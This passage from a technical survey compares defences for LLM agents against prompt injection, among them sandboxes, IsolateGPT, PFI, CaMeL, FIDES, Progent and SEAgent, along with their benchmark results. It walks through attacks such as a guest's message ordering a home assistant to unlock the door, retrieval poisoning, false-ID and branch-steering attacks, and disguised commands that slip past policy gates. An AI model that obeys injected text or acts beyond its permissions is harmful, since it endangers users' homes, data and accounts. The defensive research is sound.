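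The formula suggests two kinds of repair. Making settings files read-only for the agent shrinks W, and running the Python extension inside the sandbox shrinks R(c). Docker repaired its proxy in another way, by checking the kit's destinations against the list the developer had approved. (In that case the untrusted party was the kit's author, who needed no code inside the sandbox at all.)

The Copilot escape doesn't fit this pattern as neatly, because there the code itself got out of the container.

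Docker's other flaws of 2026 suggest that the pattern is common. Of the 12 on stack.watch's list, five concern files moved between the sandbox and the host computer or extracted from an archive, three concern network traffic or ports, and two concern credentials. One involves connections to other programs on the computer, and one affects users who start Docker Sandboxes as the superuser. None is described as a failure in how the virtual machine isolates the processor or memory. This may partly reflect where researchers looked, since such flaws are probably harder to find than a missing check on a file path.

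### What a perfect sandbox would still allow

Suppose every layer works as intended. The home assistant's lock plugin runs in its own virtual machine, can connect only to the lock, and has no access to the key that authenticates it. A guest then sends a message telling the model to open the front door, and the model calls open_front_door.

Every layer permits the guest's request because the plugin opens no forbidden file, the lock is on the allowlist, and the proxy adds the correct key for that destination. The call does not record whose words prompted it, so a sandbox cannot block the guest's request while allowing the owner's. Its designers can remove access to the lock, but then the assistant can't open the door for the owner either.

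A tighter sandbox could have kept the PocketOS agent away from the file that held the domain token, because the task did not need that file. It would not have helped in the GitHub demonstration, where the agent did both the reading and the publishing through GitHub. An allowlist would have had to include GitHub, and a credential proxy would have supplied the token for both steps.

Sandboxes also don't stop plugins from returning false information. The calendar plugin that returned the wrong dinner time acted within its permissions, so no sandbox layer would have stopped it. To prevent such mistakes, the host would have to check where the information came from and what the user asked for, and file rules and network filters don't record either.

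## Keeping untrusted data away from the planning model

A sandbox cannot distinguish the guest's order from the owner's, because a single model reads both and then writes the call to the lock. In April 2023 Simon Willison proposed a dual-model pattern that separates reading untrusted text from calling tools. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools by name. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) stresses that the privileged model cannot read the contents of these variables, since they could contain a prompt injection.

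Suppose the owner asks the home assistant to read out the guest's message. The privileged model writes a call to read_message and a reply with a placeholder for the result. The software fills in the placeholder after planning ends. If the guest has written an order to open the front door, the owner hears the order, but the door stays shut because the privileged model never reads the message.

The privileged model starts every exchange, and the quarantined model can only answer the question it receives. In OpenSSH, by contrast, the unprivileged worker starts each request and the monitor checks it.

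### IsolateGPT: a model for every app

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *ISOLATEGPT*, separate plugins, which they call apps, from one another. Each app runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model and its own memory. A central hub connects the spokes. In the home assistant, the guest's message would travel like this:

1. The owner's request goes to the hub, where a planning model picks the apps that the request needs. Here that is only the message app.
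2. The hub starts the message spoke and gives it the request, along with any stored data it needs, if the owner agrees.
3. The spoke's model reads the guest's message. If it follows his order, it looks for a way to open the door and finds that it has no lock tool.
4. The spoke asks the hub for help from another app. The part of the hub that handles this is ordinary code without a language model, and it accepts only requests in a fixed format.
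5. The hub compares the request with its own plan. The plan doesn't include the lock, so the hub shows the owner a permission dialog with a warning.

By step 3, the guest may completely control the message spoke itself. Wu and colleagues aim only to stop attacks from spreading between apps, not to prevent them within a single app. An app that can both read and send messages could still try to send the guest something private, although IsolateGPT asks the user before any irreversible action, such as sending an email.

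The researchers tested IsolateGPT with GPT-4 on 1,598 attacks, most of them from InjecAgent, a published collection of prompt injections for agents with tools. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, a permission dialog appeared in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning, so at most 7.6% of the attacks could have succeeded even if the user had approved every request. The researchers did not measure how many requests real users would approve.

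For ordinary work, they used 103 queries from test sets published with LangChain. IsolateGPT and the system without isolation gave equally many correct answers on the queries that needed apps, which is the basis for the claim that isolation costs no functionality. The added time was under 30% for 75.73% of the queries. That figure depends heavily on the mix, because 42 of the 103 queries needed no app at all:

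| Kind of query | Queries | Without isolation | IsolateGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

*Average time per query, from Wu and colleagues.*

Queries that used several apps took about twice as long. The test granted every permission automatically, so these times exclude the seconds a user would spend reading permission dialogs. On a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

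Ji and colleagues later got much worse results from IsolateGPT on API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools and 214 tasks:

| Tools in the task | Correct, no defence | Correct, IsolateGPT | Honest tasks flagged as attacks | Time, no defence | Time, IsolateGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 54% | 5% | 10.8 s | 22.0 s |
| 2 | 79% | 37% | 18% | 10.4 s | 34.1 s |
| 3 or more | 63% | 37% | 6% | 15.5 s | 64.4 s |

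*Results from Ji and colleagues, rounded.*

The SEAgent paper summarises IsolateGPT's drop in task success as up to 34%. This figure matches the gap between IsolateGPT and SEAgent on tasks with two tools. Compared with the undefended agent, IsolateGPT's drop on those tasks is 42 percentage points.

The scoring explains part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues mainly score the final answer, which an agent can get right without following the expected steps. When apps had to exchange data, 95% of the final answers were right, but only 76% of the intermediate steps matched the expected ones. Ji and colleagues measure the share of tool calls and arguments that match a reference solution, so an unexpected step counts as an error. Their tasks were also harder, since even the undefended agent got a fifth to a third of them wrong, and they merged each multi-turn conversation into one long request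 that the hub had to plan in one go. They had a competing system to promote, but they are probably right that the LangChain queries were too simple to reveal much. Both teams found that isolation at least doubles the time for tasks with several tools.

### Two ways past the hub

Ji and colleagues also attacked IsolateGPT through its retrieval database. In one setting, the poisoned text went straight to the hub's planning model, which followed it and opened the front door. Across three groups of attacks, 43% to 55% succeeded, compared with 50% to 80% against an agent with no defence.

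Wu and colleagues called the hub's judgement reasonably reliable because it rests on vetted app descriptions and vetted data in the hub's memory. Under the attack, the hub can no longer rely on that vetting. The hub isolates the apps from one another but does not isolate its own planner from the text it retrieves, so poisoned text can change the plan that the hub later uses to recognise suspicious requests.

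The other attack used an anonymous spoke, whose permissions IsolateGPT did not check in detail. This spoke handles the work between steps when the hub's plan has several, as when the owner asks the assistant to read a message and then give a new guest access. Poisoned text from the first step entered the spoke's context, and the spoke opened the door without any warning. The attack succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases. Developers could fix this flaw by applying the usual check to every spoke, but protecting the hub would require a different way of planning.

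### Prompt Flow Integrity: trusted and untrusted agents

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, separate data by its source and not by app. Their system, PFI, has a trusted agent with a token for all the user's tools and an untrusted agent with a token for few tools or none. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to give her daughter access to the door, using the ID in a recent message:

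1. The trusted agent reads the request and calls read_message.
2. PFI stores the message in a table and gives the trusted agent only an identifier, such as #DATA0.
3. The trusted agent sends #DATA0 to a new untrusted agent and asks for one field, the daughter's ID.
4. The untrusted agent reads the message and answers. PFI stores the answer too and passes back #DATA1.
5. The trusted agent calls grant_front_door_access with #DATA1 as the argument.
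6. The untrusted agent has no right to use the lock, so PFI stops and shows the owner the actual ID, where it came from and what the call would do with it.

If the message contains an order to open the door, the trusted agent never receives it. But a wrong ID still reaches the lock call, and the owner has to notice it in step 6.

The rule behind step 6 also covers the agent's final answer, because an attacker could plant a phishing link there. By default, PFI alerts the owner before giving her a guest's message, even if she only wants to hear it. She can avoid the alert by marking the source as trusted, but then the source's text goes directly to the trusted agent.

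Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated work with mail, banking, chat and travel tools, and on operating-system tasks adapted from the AgentBench benchmark. They added false data as well as injected instructions to both.

| | AgentDojo | AgentBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed, no defence | 81% | 89% |
| Completed with no successful attack, no defence | 12% | 0% |
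| Completed with no successful attack, PFI | 62% | 68% |
| Alerts per task, PFI | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Added time, PFI | 63% | 215% |
| Added tokens, PFI | 91% | 254% |

*Results from Kim and colleagues, rounded.*

No attack succeeded against PFI with any of the four 2024 models that Kim and colleagues used. But they count an attack as blocked whenever PFI raises an alert, since the user may refuse the request. This result therefore depends on the user refusing every bad request, although she sees one or two alerts in an average task and most of the requests she ordinarily sees are harmless. They also report no false alarms, because they define an alert as false only if the data was trusted or the action needed no special rights. A warning about an honest guest's message therefore counts as correct. An agent that asked about every call would have raised 4.1 alerts per AgentDojo task, so PFI spares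 the user many of them.

PFI kept the agent from completing about a fifth of the tasks. In a review of 108 tasks that the undefended agent had completed and PFI had not, the model used the data identifiers wrongly in 55% and put a poor question to the untrusted agent in 21%. Later models may make fewer of these mistakes, particularly if developers train them for this.

In the same tests, attackers succeeded in 72% of the AgentDojo tasks against Kim and colleagues' own version of IsolateGPT, while Ji and colleagues measured 0.8%. The two figures measure different things because Kim and colleagues include planted false data, count a task as attacked if any kind of attack on it works, and include injections that stay within one app, which IsolateGPT was never meant to stop. The gap is still very large, and differences between the two teams' set-ups may account for some of it.

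### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. Its privileged model writes the entire plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. For the daughter's ID, a simplified plan would be:

```
message = read_message()
id = ask_quarantined_model("the daughter's ID", message)
grant_front_door_access(id)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The quarantined model works like a function that turns text into a value. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and permitted uses (CaMeL calls these labels capabilities), and before every tool call it runs policies that can inspect the labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a way to verify such plans before they run, explains that an injection can change only the value of a variable and cannot add a line to the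 program. If the request is to read a message aloud, the program contains no call to the lock, so nothing the guest writes can open the door.

AgentDojo is the usual test for CaMeL, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes CaMeL's results on it as strong. But the tasks are fairly easy to plan in advance. CaMeL's programs for them average about 52 lines and five tool calls.

Ji and colleagues defeated the CaMeL defence with a changed ID. CaMeL produced the right plan for the request above, but the quarantined model returned the ID that the attacker had added to the message, and CaMeL then ran each line of the plan as written.

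This attack left CaMeL's guarantee about the plan intact. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) write that separating the models guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that only the planner determines which calls run and under what conditions. Two of them, Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, also worked on CaMeL. They write that separation does not prevent attacks on data-flow security, in which untrusted data manipulates the arguments of those calls. Policies and capabilities are supposed to stop such attacks. Ji and colleagues mention no policy that applied to the lock, so their attack exploited a missing policy. They report one successful case without a success rate.

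That policy would be hard to write, though. It could refuse any ID that comes from a message, but then the owner's honest request would fail as well. It could accept IDs only from messages that the daughter sent, but in this attack the true and false IDs were in the same message. A rule that sees only labels must treat two values alike if their labels are the same:

ℓ(true ID) = ℓ(false ID) ⇒ P(true ID) = P(false ID)

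where ℓ gives the label of a value and P is the policy's decision. To tell the two apart, the system needs information from somewhere else, such as a list of the family's IDs or an answer from the owner. She would be in the same position as with PFI, looking at an ID that she may not know by heart.

### FIDES: labels with a stated flow rule

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft make the rules for labels explicit. Their system, FIDES, which they describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives every piece of data a label (i, S). The first part, i, is its integrity, either T for trusted or U for untrusted. The second, S, is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

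(i₁, S₁) ⊔ (i₂, S₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, S₁ ∩ S₂)

where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is T only if both parts are T. One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who could read both ingredients may read the result. If the owner and her sister may read the calendar, and only the owner may read her mail, then a summary of both is for the owner alone.

Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two conditions. Let ℓ_f be the label of the context in which the model chose the tool f, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the arguments. A consequential call, meaning one with effects that matter, may run only if

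integrity(ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = T

and a call may send out an argument with readers S only if

R ⊆ S

where R is everybody who would receive it. In words, untrusted data must not influence an important action, and information must not reach people who have no right to it. The second condition alone would not stop a prompt injection, but it would limit what the attacker could learn.

When the owner asks to hear the guest's message, its text has the label U, and adding it to the context would make the context untrusted. FIDES therefore puts the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It does the same with any result that fewer people may read than the context so far, so the owner's private calendar would normally go into a variable too, even though it is trusted. Results that are both trusted and public stay in the context, where the planner can read them and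 adjust its next step, which makes FIDES more flexible than hiding everything. Costa and colleagues also treat answers to the user as inconsequential by default, so the owner hears the message without the alert that PFI would raise.

The planner may open the variable if it has to. The context then has the label U, and the first condition blocks calls to the lock. For the daughter's ID, the context is still trusted but the argument is not, so FIDES refuses the call. This stops both Ji and colleagues' attack and the honest request. Developers can relax the condition for particular arguments. For a message, they might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body. In a call that gives somebody access to a house, the ID is the argument that most needs protection.

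FIDES can also limit how much information an untrusted source contributes. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to pick one item from a short list, and the software enforces the format. A choice among k items carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries at most one, far too little to hold a hidden instruction. A policy may therefore let such an answer influence an important action. This works well if the answer decides which of two folders a message goes into. But if the owner says "open the door if the guest says he has arrived", a dishonest guest can get the door opened by falsely saying that he has.

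On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when suitable policies were active. Without policy checks, every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The basic agent must have been under the same policies, which often block it after it reads untrusted data. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, which is the better measure of how much its extra machinery reduces task completion.

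### Information that escapes through choices

Labels on data don't cover everything an outsider can learn. Suppose a plan switches on the porch light if a private message mentions a party. The call that switches on the light contains no private text, but a neighbour who knows the plan can tell from the light whether the message mentions a party.

FIDES guarantees "explicit secrecy", which covers data that moves directly from one place to another but not what somebody could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a stronger guarantee would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which they consider too restrictive.

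*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses formal proofs to compare such designs. In a dual-model agent without labels, an injection can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends out. With CaMeL-style labels and a monitor that reads them, the proof holds whatever the quarantined model answers. The paper treats plans that branch on labelled data separately, because the choice of branch can reveal information. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this channel by also labelling values according to the conditions that led to them, but the proofs do not cover that mode.

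*The LLMbda Calculus* is more critical, concluding that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for agents that write arbitrary programs. In one of its examples, a program skips a branch that would have changed a variable. CaMeL never labels that variable, even though its unchanged value reveals how the condition turned out. For the home assistant, this leak is a smaller worry than a guest who can open the door, since most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of one bit. It matters more when a program can repeat the leak many times.

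### What the planning model still reads

The planner still reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and all these designs assume that both are safe. Costa and colleagues state this assumption, Kim and colleagues assume that tools work as their developers intended, and Wu and colleagues rely on an app store to review descriptions. A poisoned description could therefore influence the plan from the start. Li, Cui and colleagues exploited this by getting IsolateGPT's planner to insert their hostile tool after a real one.

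A request that comes from another agent may contain untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines an injection that an attacker stores in a database and that then passes between agents. A CaMeL agent keeps such text away from its own planner. But if it includes the text in a request to a second agent, that agent's planner may treat it as a trusted user's request. To prevent this, the first agent would have to send the labels that mark the text as untrusted, and the second agent would have to enforce them.

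### When the next step depends on the data

"Read the guest's message and deal with it" is a reasonable thing to ask of an assistant. No plan written beforehand can carry it out, because the right action depends on what the guest wrote. Costa and colleagues define the difference formally. Let D be the set of situations in which the user might make a request, and let A(d) be the set of action sequences that would fulfil it in situation d. The task is data-independent if

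⋂ { A(d) : d ∈ D } ≠ ∅

or, in words, if at least one sequence of calls works in every situation. Sending the sister the time of Saturday's dinner meets this condition, because the assistant makes the same two calls whatever the time is and passes it along in a variable. Dealing with the guest's message does not, since he might be locked out, or asking for the wifi password, or saying goodbye.

Each design handles such tasks by giving up some convenience or some protection. IsolateGPT lets the message spoke request other apps and relies on the owner to judge each request. In PFI, the trusted agent can ask the owner to let it treat a piece of untrusted text as instructions. If she approves, PFI adds the text to the trusted context unchanged, and nothing protects her from whatever else it contains. FIDES can reduce the message to a choice from a fixed list, which covers only cases anticipated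 in advance, or it can let the planner read the message, in which case the planner loses access to the lock. A CaMeL planner can write a branch for every case it foresees.

Approval works best when the untrusted text is short and the user can judge it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The guide might come from an attacker and contain a command that installs malware. PFI shows the user the text and asks whether they trust it, but a user who needs an agent to run the commands may not be able to judge them.

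### Planning for a screen that the planner never sees

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem least suited to this approach, because they normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, and the screen may contain an attacker's text. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents. Their planner writes a complete program before it sees the screen, with a branch for each possible situation. A quarantined vision model then answers questions such as whether the browser is open or where a button is, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

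These programs average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of each program is fallback code that does not run in a given session. Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system kept up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model and improved a small open model by up to 19%. Both figures allow several attempts and count a task as done if any attempt succeeds. The 57% is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had evidently completed without the defence. With the defence, 62 of them succeeded within five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first. The 19% compares the defended small model, which completed 29.0% of all tasks within three attempts, with the undefended one, which completed 24.4%, apparently with a single attempt.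 With a single attempt, the defended model reaches about 22% by the same calculation, slightly below the undefended one. A user who can't tell which of several attempts succeeded gets the single-attempt result. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a program could choose among the plans, but they did not build one.

The scores depended more on the planning model than on the model that looks at the screen, so better planners should raise them. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88×. A version based on FIDES completed a similar share of tasks, but its overhead was 29.6× because it calls the planner again at every step with the whole history.

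Foerster and colleagues then tested their own design against an attacker who knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the plan. This attacker cannot add an action, so he tries to make the vision model give a false answer that sends the program down a branch he prefers, which the researchers call branch steering. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan had a routine for closing such notices, so when the vision model mistook the advertisement for one, the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

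The researchers tried two extra checks. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, which exposed only some of the advertisements. The other used additional models to verify the vision model's output, but it was poor at distinguishing fake notices from real ones without rejecting many harmless actions. An advertisement with small, deliberately computed changes to its pixels got past both checks, even when they were set to be very strict.

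The tests did not use CaMeL's policies, which would be difficult to add. A policy can refer to the recipient of an email, but a click has only a position on the screen, and its meaning depends on what is under the pointer. The separation still limits the damage, because the attacker can use only actions that the plan already contains. Almost any browsing task routinely includes closing a cookie notice, and an attacker can exploit that step with one false answer. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker would have to predict a much more specific plan and cause several false answers that fit together.

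## Checking each tool call against a policy

CaMeL and FIDES check labels before tool calls, but they also require developers to rebuild the agent around a planner that is not exposed to untrusted text. A host can instead keep an ordinary agent and add only a reference monitor, a program outside the model that checks each proposed call and then allows it, denies it or asks the user.

Surapani and colleagues base this approach on complete mediation, the rule that a system should check every access when it happens. The monitor also has to cover every route to the tools, including direct calls made with a token the agent has found, such as the call that deleted PocketOS's database.

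A monitor made of ordinary code gives the same answer whenever the call and the policy are the same, but a language model may not. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 cases five times. Across the three models, 78.1% of the dangerous operations were permitted. This figure overstates how readily the models act without asking, because Jing assumes that an agent approves its own requests and so counts a request for confirmation as permission. The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, five runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

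### One policy and two calls

Suppose the owner asks the home assistant to read out the guest's message. A policy for this request could have three rules:

```
allow  read_message   if sender = "guest"
ask    send_message   if recipient = "guest"
deny   everything else
```

The model first proposes read_message with "guest" as the sender. The first rule matches, so the monitor passes the call to the plugin, and the guest's text enters the context with an instruction to open the front door. If the model follows this instruction and proposes open_front_door, neither of the first two rules matches, and the monitor denies the call. It returns an error to the model, which can still read the message aloud.

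The monitor never reads the message, so the guest's wording can't change what it allows. It also doesn't need to determine whose words prompted the call, because this policy lets nobody open the door. But it would also refuse if the owner had asked to open the door. The policy therefore has to either change with each request or be broad enough to cover all the owner's requests.

Checking calls one by one also misses harm that builds up across calls. For example, a rule that allows payments of up to €50 also allows a hundred €50 payments, which total €5,000. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

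### Rules from developers and from plugins

Developers know what their tools do, but they write a policy before they know what a user will ask for. The policy therefore has to permit whatever an honest user might need, which is usually far more than one task requires. Handwritten rules also contain mistakes, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, and a monitor will enforce a mistaken rule like any other.

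A plugin's author can supply rules in a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the plugin needs. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches one for an MCP file server. The manifest would name the server and its version, list the operations with their argument types, restrict each permission to a stated scope, set an expiry time and carry the publisher's signature. The manifest is an illustration, and the paper includes no production test of it.

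*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system modelled on Android's permissions. A manifest lists the resources a plugin may use, such as files, network addresses and secrets. An enforcement engine runs the plugin's code unchanged and blocks access to everything else. In the paper's example, the code of a Google Maps plugin quietly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. If the manifest lists only Google's address, the connection fails.

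The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and showed that software could generate manifests from source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the plugins' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes, and confirmed that the system's list of permissions covered everything their plugins needed. Enforcement added an average of 0.6 milliseconds.

Generating manifests automatically works best for honest plugins. If the software correctly analyzes a malicious plugin's code, it may list the attacker's address among the required permissions, and a person has to notice it. Bühler and colleagues also state that access control cannot prevent attacks that stay within the permitted actions. A message plugin with access to the mail service can send any message, because the manifest describes the plugin, not the user's request. AgentBound still removes much of the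 ambient authority that local plugins inherit from the user's account.

### Progent: a policy for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. The rules name tools and set conditions on their arguments, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows.

Letting a model change the policy is risky, because the model reads tool results that may contain an attacker's text. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. Let L(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

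L(P′) ⊆ L(P)

or, in words, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Progent applies narrowings automatically, while an expansion needs approval. A change that drops one permission and adds another has to count as an expansion as well, or an attacker could exchange a harmless permission for a dangerous one.

The paper's example is a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says:

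1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model narrows the posting rule to that recipient, and Progent applies the change at once.
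4. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, the solver reports an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

This lets Progent handle requests whose next step depends on the data, which are difficult for agents that plan everything in advance. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks on agents, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful as before, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

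Progent guarantees that the agent's permissions can only shrink unless somebody approves an expansion. The strength of this protection depends on the approver, which an operator can set to refuse every expansion, ask a person, or accept them all. With the last setting, the solver detects the attack in step 4, but Progent still grants the permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The warning seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, and the solver addresses this risk only if the approver is careful.

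Narrowing a policy can also do harm. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to give her daughter access to the door, using the ID in a recent message. The request doesn't contain the ID, so the first policy may have to allow grant_front_door_access with any ID. If an attacker has added a false ID to the message, the model may narrow the rule to that ID, which shuts out the daughter. The solver accepts the new policy because it allows fewer calls than the old one, and the formal guarantee still holds because no permission has grown.

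A policy on tool calls doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. An attacker can get the agent to give a false answer or include a phishing link in its reply without any forbidden tool call.

### SEAgent: rules about paths

Progent's rules apply to one call at a time. The rules in SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, also take into account what happened earlier in the same request. SEAgent draws a graph as the agent works, with a node for every user, agent, tool call and retrieval database, and an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. If the guest's message leads the assistant to the lock, the path is

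owner → assistant → read_message → assistant → open_front_door

Each tool has five labels. For the home assistant they might be:

| Label | Possible values | read_message | open_front_door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | External | Physical |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | Moderate | High |
| Integrity of the result | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |
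| Privacy of the result | General, personal | Personal | General |

*Labels and values from Ji and colleagues; the last two columns are an illustration.*

Each policy describes a kind of path and what to do about it. The main policy denies a call if its path begins at an external tool with unfiltered results and the call writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The path above matches, so the policy denies the call to open the door. A second policy stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. The other two block unverified databases and unverified agents from reaching any tool above low sensitivity, even when an unverified agent acts through a trusted one. The policy on unverified agents therefore blocks the search agent's request for the lock agent to open the door, because the path still begins with the search agent.

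A path through an earlier request could evade such rules, so SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each request. If the next request needs information from an earlier one, a memory model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores them with their place in the graph.

Under these labels, SEAgent would stop the false-ID attack that worked against CaMeL. Like FIDES, it would also refuse the owner's honest request, because the request and the attack follow the same path.

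Ji and colleagues report a 0% attack success rate for SEAgent on InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Against an undefended agent, 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. On ordinary API-Bank tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none that needed one or two tools and 5% of those that needed three or more. Policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds in a separate test. Adding the memory component slightly raised correctness on API-Bank tasks with one tool and on those with three or more, but lowered it from 74% to 50% on two-tool tasks.

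### What the 0% depends on

The result assumes trustworthy tools and correct labels. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people checked them. The labels can't change while the agent runs, and the right label is not always obvious. Both false alarms on API-Bank came from a Wikipedia tool that the researchers had labelled unfiltered. They suggest labelling it trusted in a real deployment, which would remove the false alarms but also let anyone who can edit Wikipedia influence sensitive calls.

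A larger weakness is that SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. There is a reason for this choice, since a path rule that refused everything unfamiliar would stop many legitimate tasks. But with this default, the 0% result applies only to attacks that the four rules were written to catch.

SEAgent's rules may miss the 2023 attack on ChatGPT's plugins, in which the model read an email and sent it out in a web request. If developers label both the mail tool and the web tool as "read", SEAgent would allow the theft, because its main rule covers only writing and executing, and its second rule covers only the tool for sending email. Ji and colleagues don't claim that their rules are exhaustive, and an operator who thought of this case could add a rule for it.

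There is also less evidence for groups of agents. The researchers demonstrated the defence against confused deputies in a case study because they lacked a large benchmark. They also ran a multi-agent test of ordinary travel and mortgage tasks, but they switched off the labels and policies, so it measures speed and token use, not false alarms.

When a rule requires SEAgent to ask the user for approval, the user can choose to always allow that pattern. This creates a permanent exception that takes precedence over the general rule, so a tired user could disable much of the policy.

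### Separating the proposal from the approval

Jing's own system divides the work of running commands on a computer among four parts. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The agent has no write access to the gate, its 17 rules or the log.

The agent can submit either an ordinary command or a structured intent, which specifies a named operation and full file paths. With a structured intent, the gate does not have to interpret a command language in which an attacker can write the same thing in dozens of ways. Each approval can be used only once, and only if the file's contents are exactly those the gate examined.

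The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden one, 31 attempts to change or reuse something already approved, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system. The main figures come from 117 disguised operations that could really have run:

| Version | Disguised operations permitted | Share |
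|---|---:|---:|
| No checks | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with file contents checked again before execution | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

*Shares from Jing; most of the counts are arithmetic from them.*

The sandbox accounts for the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. It caught operations whose wording got past the gate, such as a file path written in an unusual form, because the operating system enforces its limits on the file the path leads to. Rechecking the file contents made no difference to this group, but it raised the block rate for changes made after approval from 61.3% to 90.3%.

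The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised operations against the real sandbox, and 66 gave a usable result. Five of those 66 (7.6%) took effect. The close agreement is partly luck, because none of these five was among the five the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted folder, on a different drive that the real sandbox did not protect against deletion.

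Running the attacks also exposed four defects that design review had missed:

- An undefined variable made two kinds of structured intent fail every time. The gate treated each failure as a denial, so the system looked stricter than it was.
- The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once, from 10% with two writers to 31% with eight.
- The gate checked the description of an approved action but not the file behind it. An agent could obtain approval and then swap the file. In two of seven such tests, the swapped file deleted a decoy.
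- An agent could use the same approval again.

Jing repaired all four defects. The first is the easiest to overlook, because the number of blocked attacks rises when part of the system is broken. Only tests of legitimate work reveal such a defect.

In this test, one researcher evaluated a system they had designed, using a single Windows computer. The test starts with an action the agent has already proposed, so it doesn't measure how often a real model would propose such an action.

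### Showing the model fewer tools

A host can also remove a tool from the list it gives the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) argues that every visible tool is a form of temporary authority, because an injected instruction can lead the model to call it. The host still has to refuse calls to removed tools, since a model could name a tool it was not offered.

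Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG) needs a description of each tool that lists what must be true before the tool can run and what it makes true afterwards. At each step, the host works out a path from the current state to the goal and offers the model only the next tool on that path. A risky tool also needs an authorisation fact. For example, send_email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

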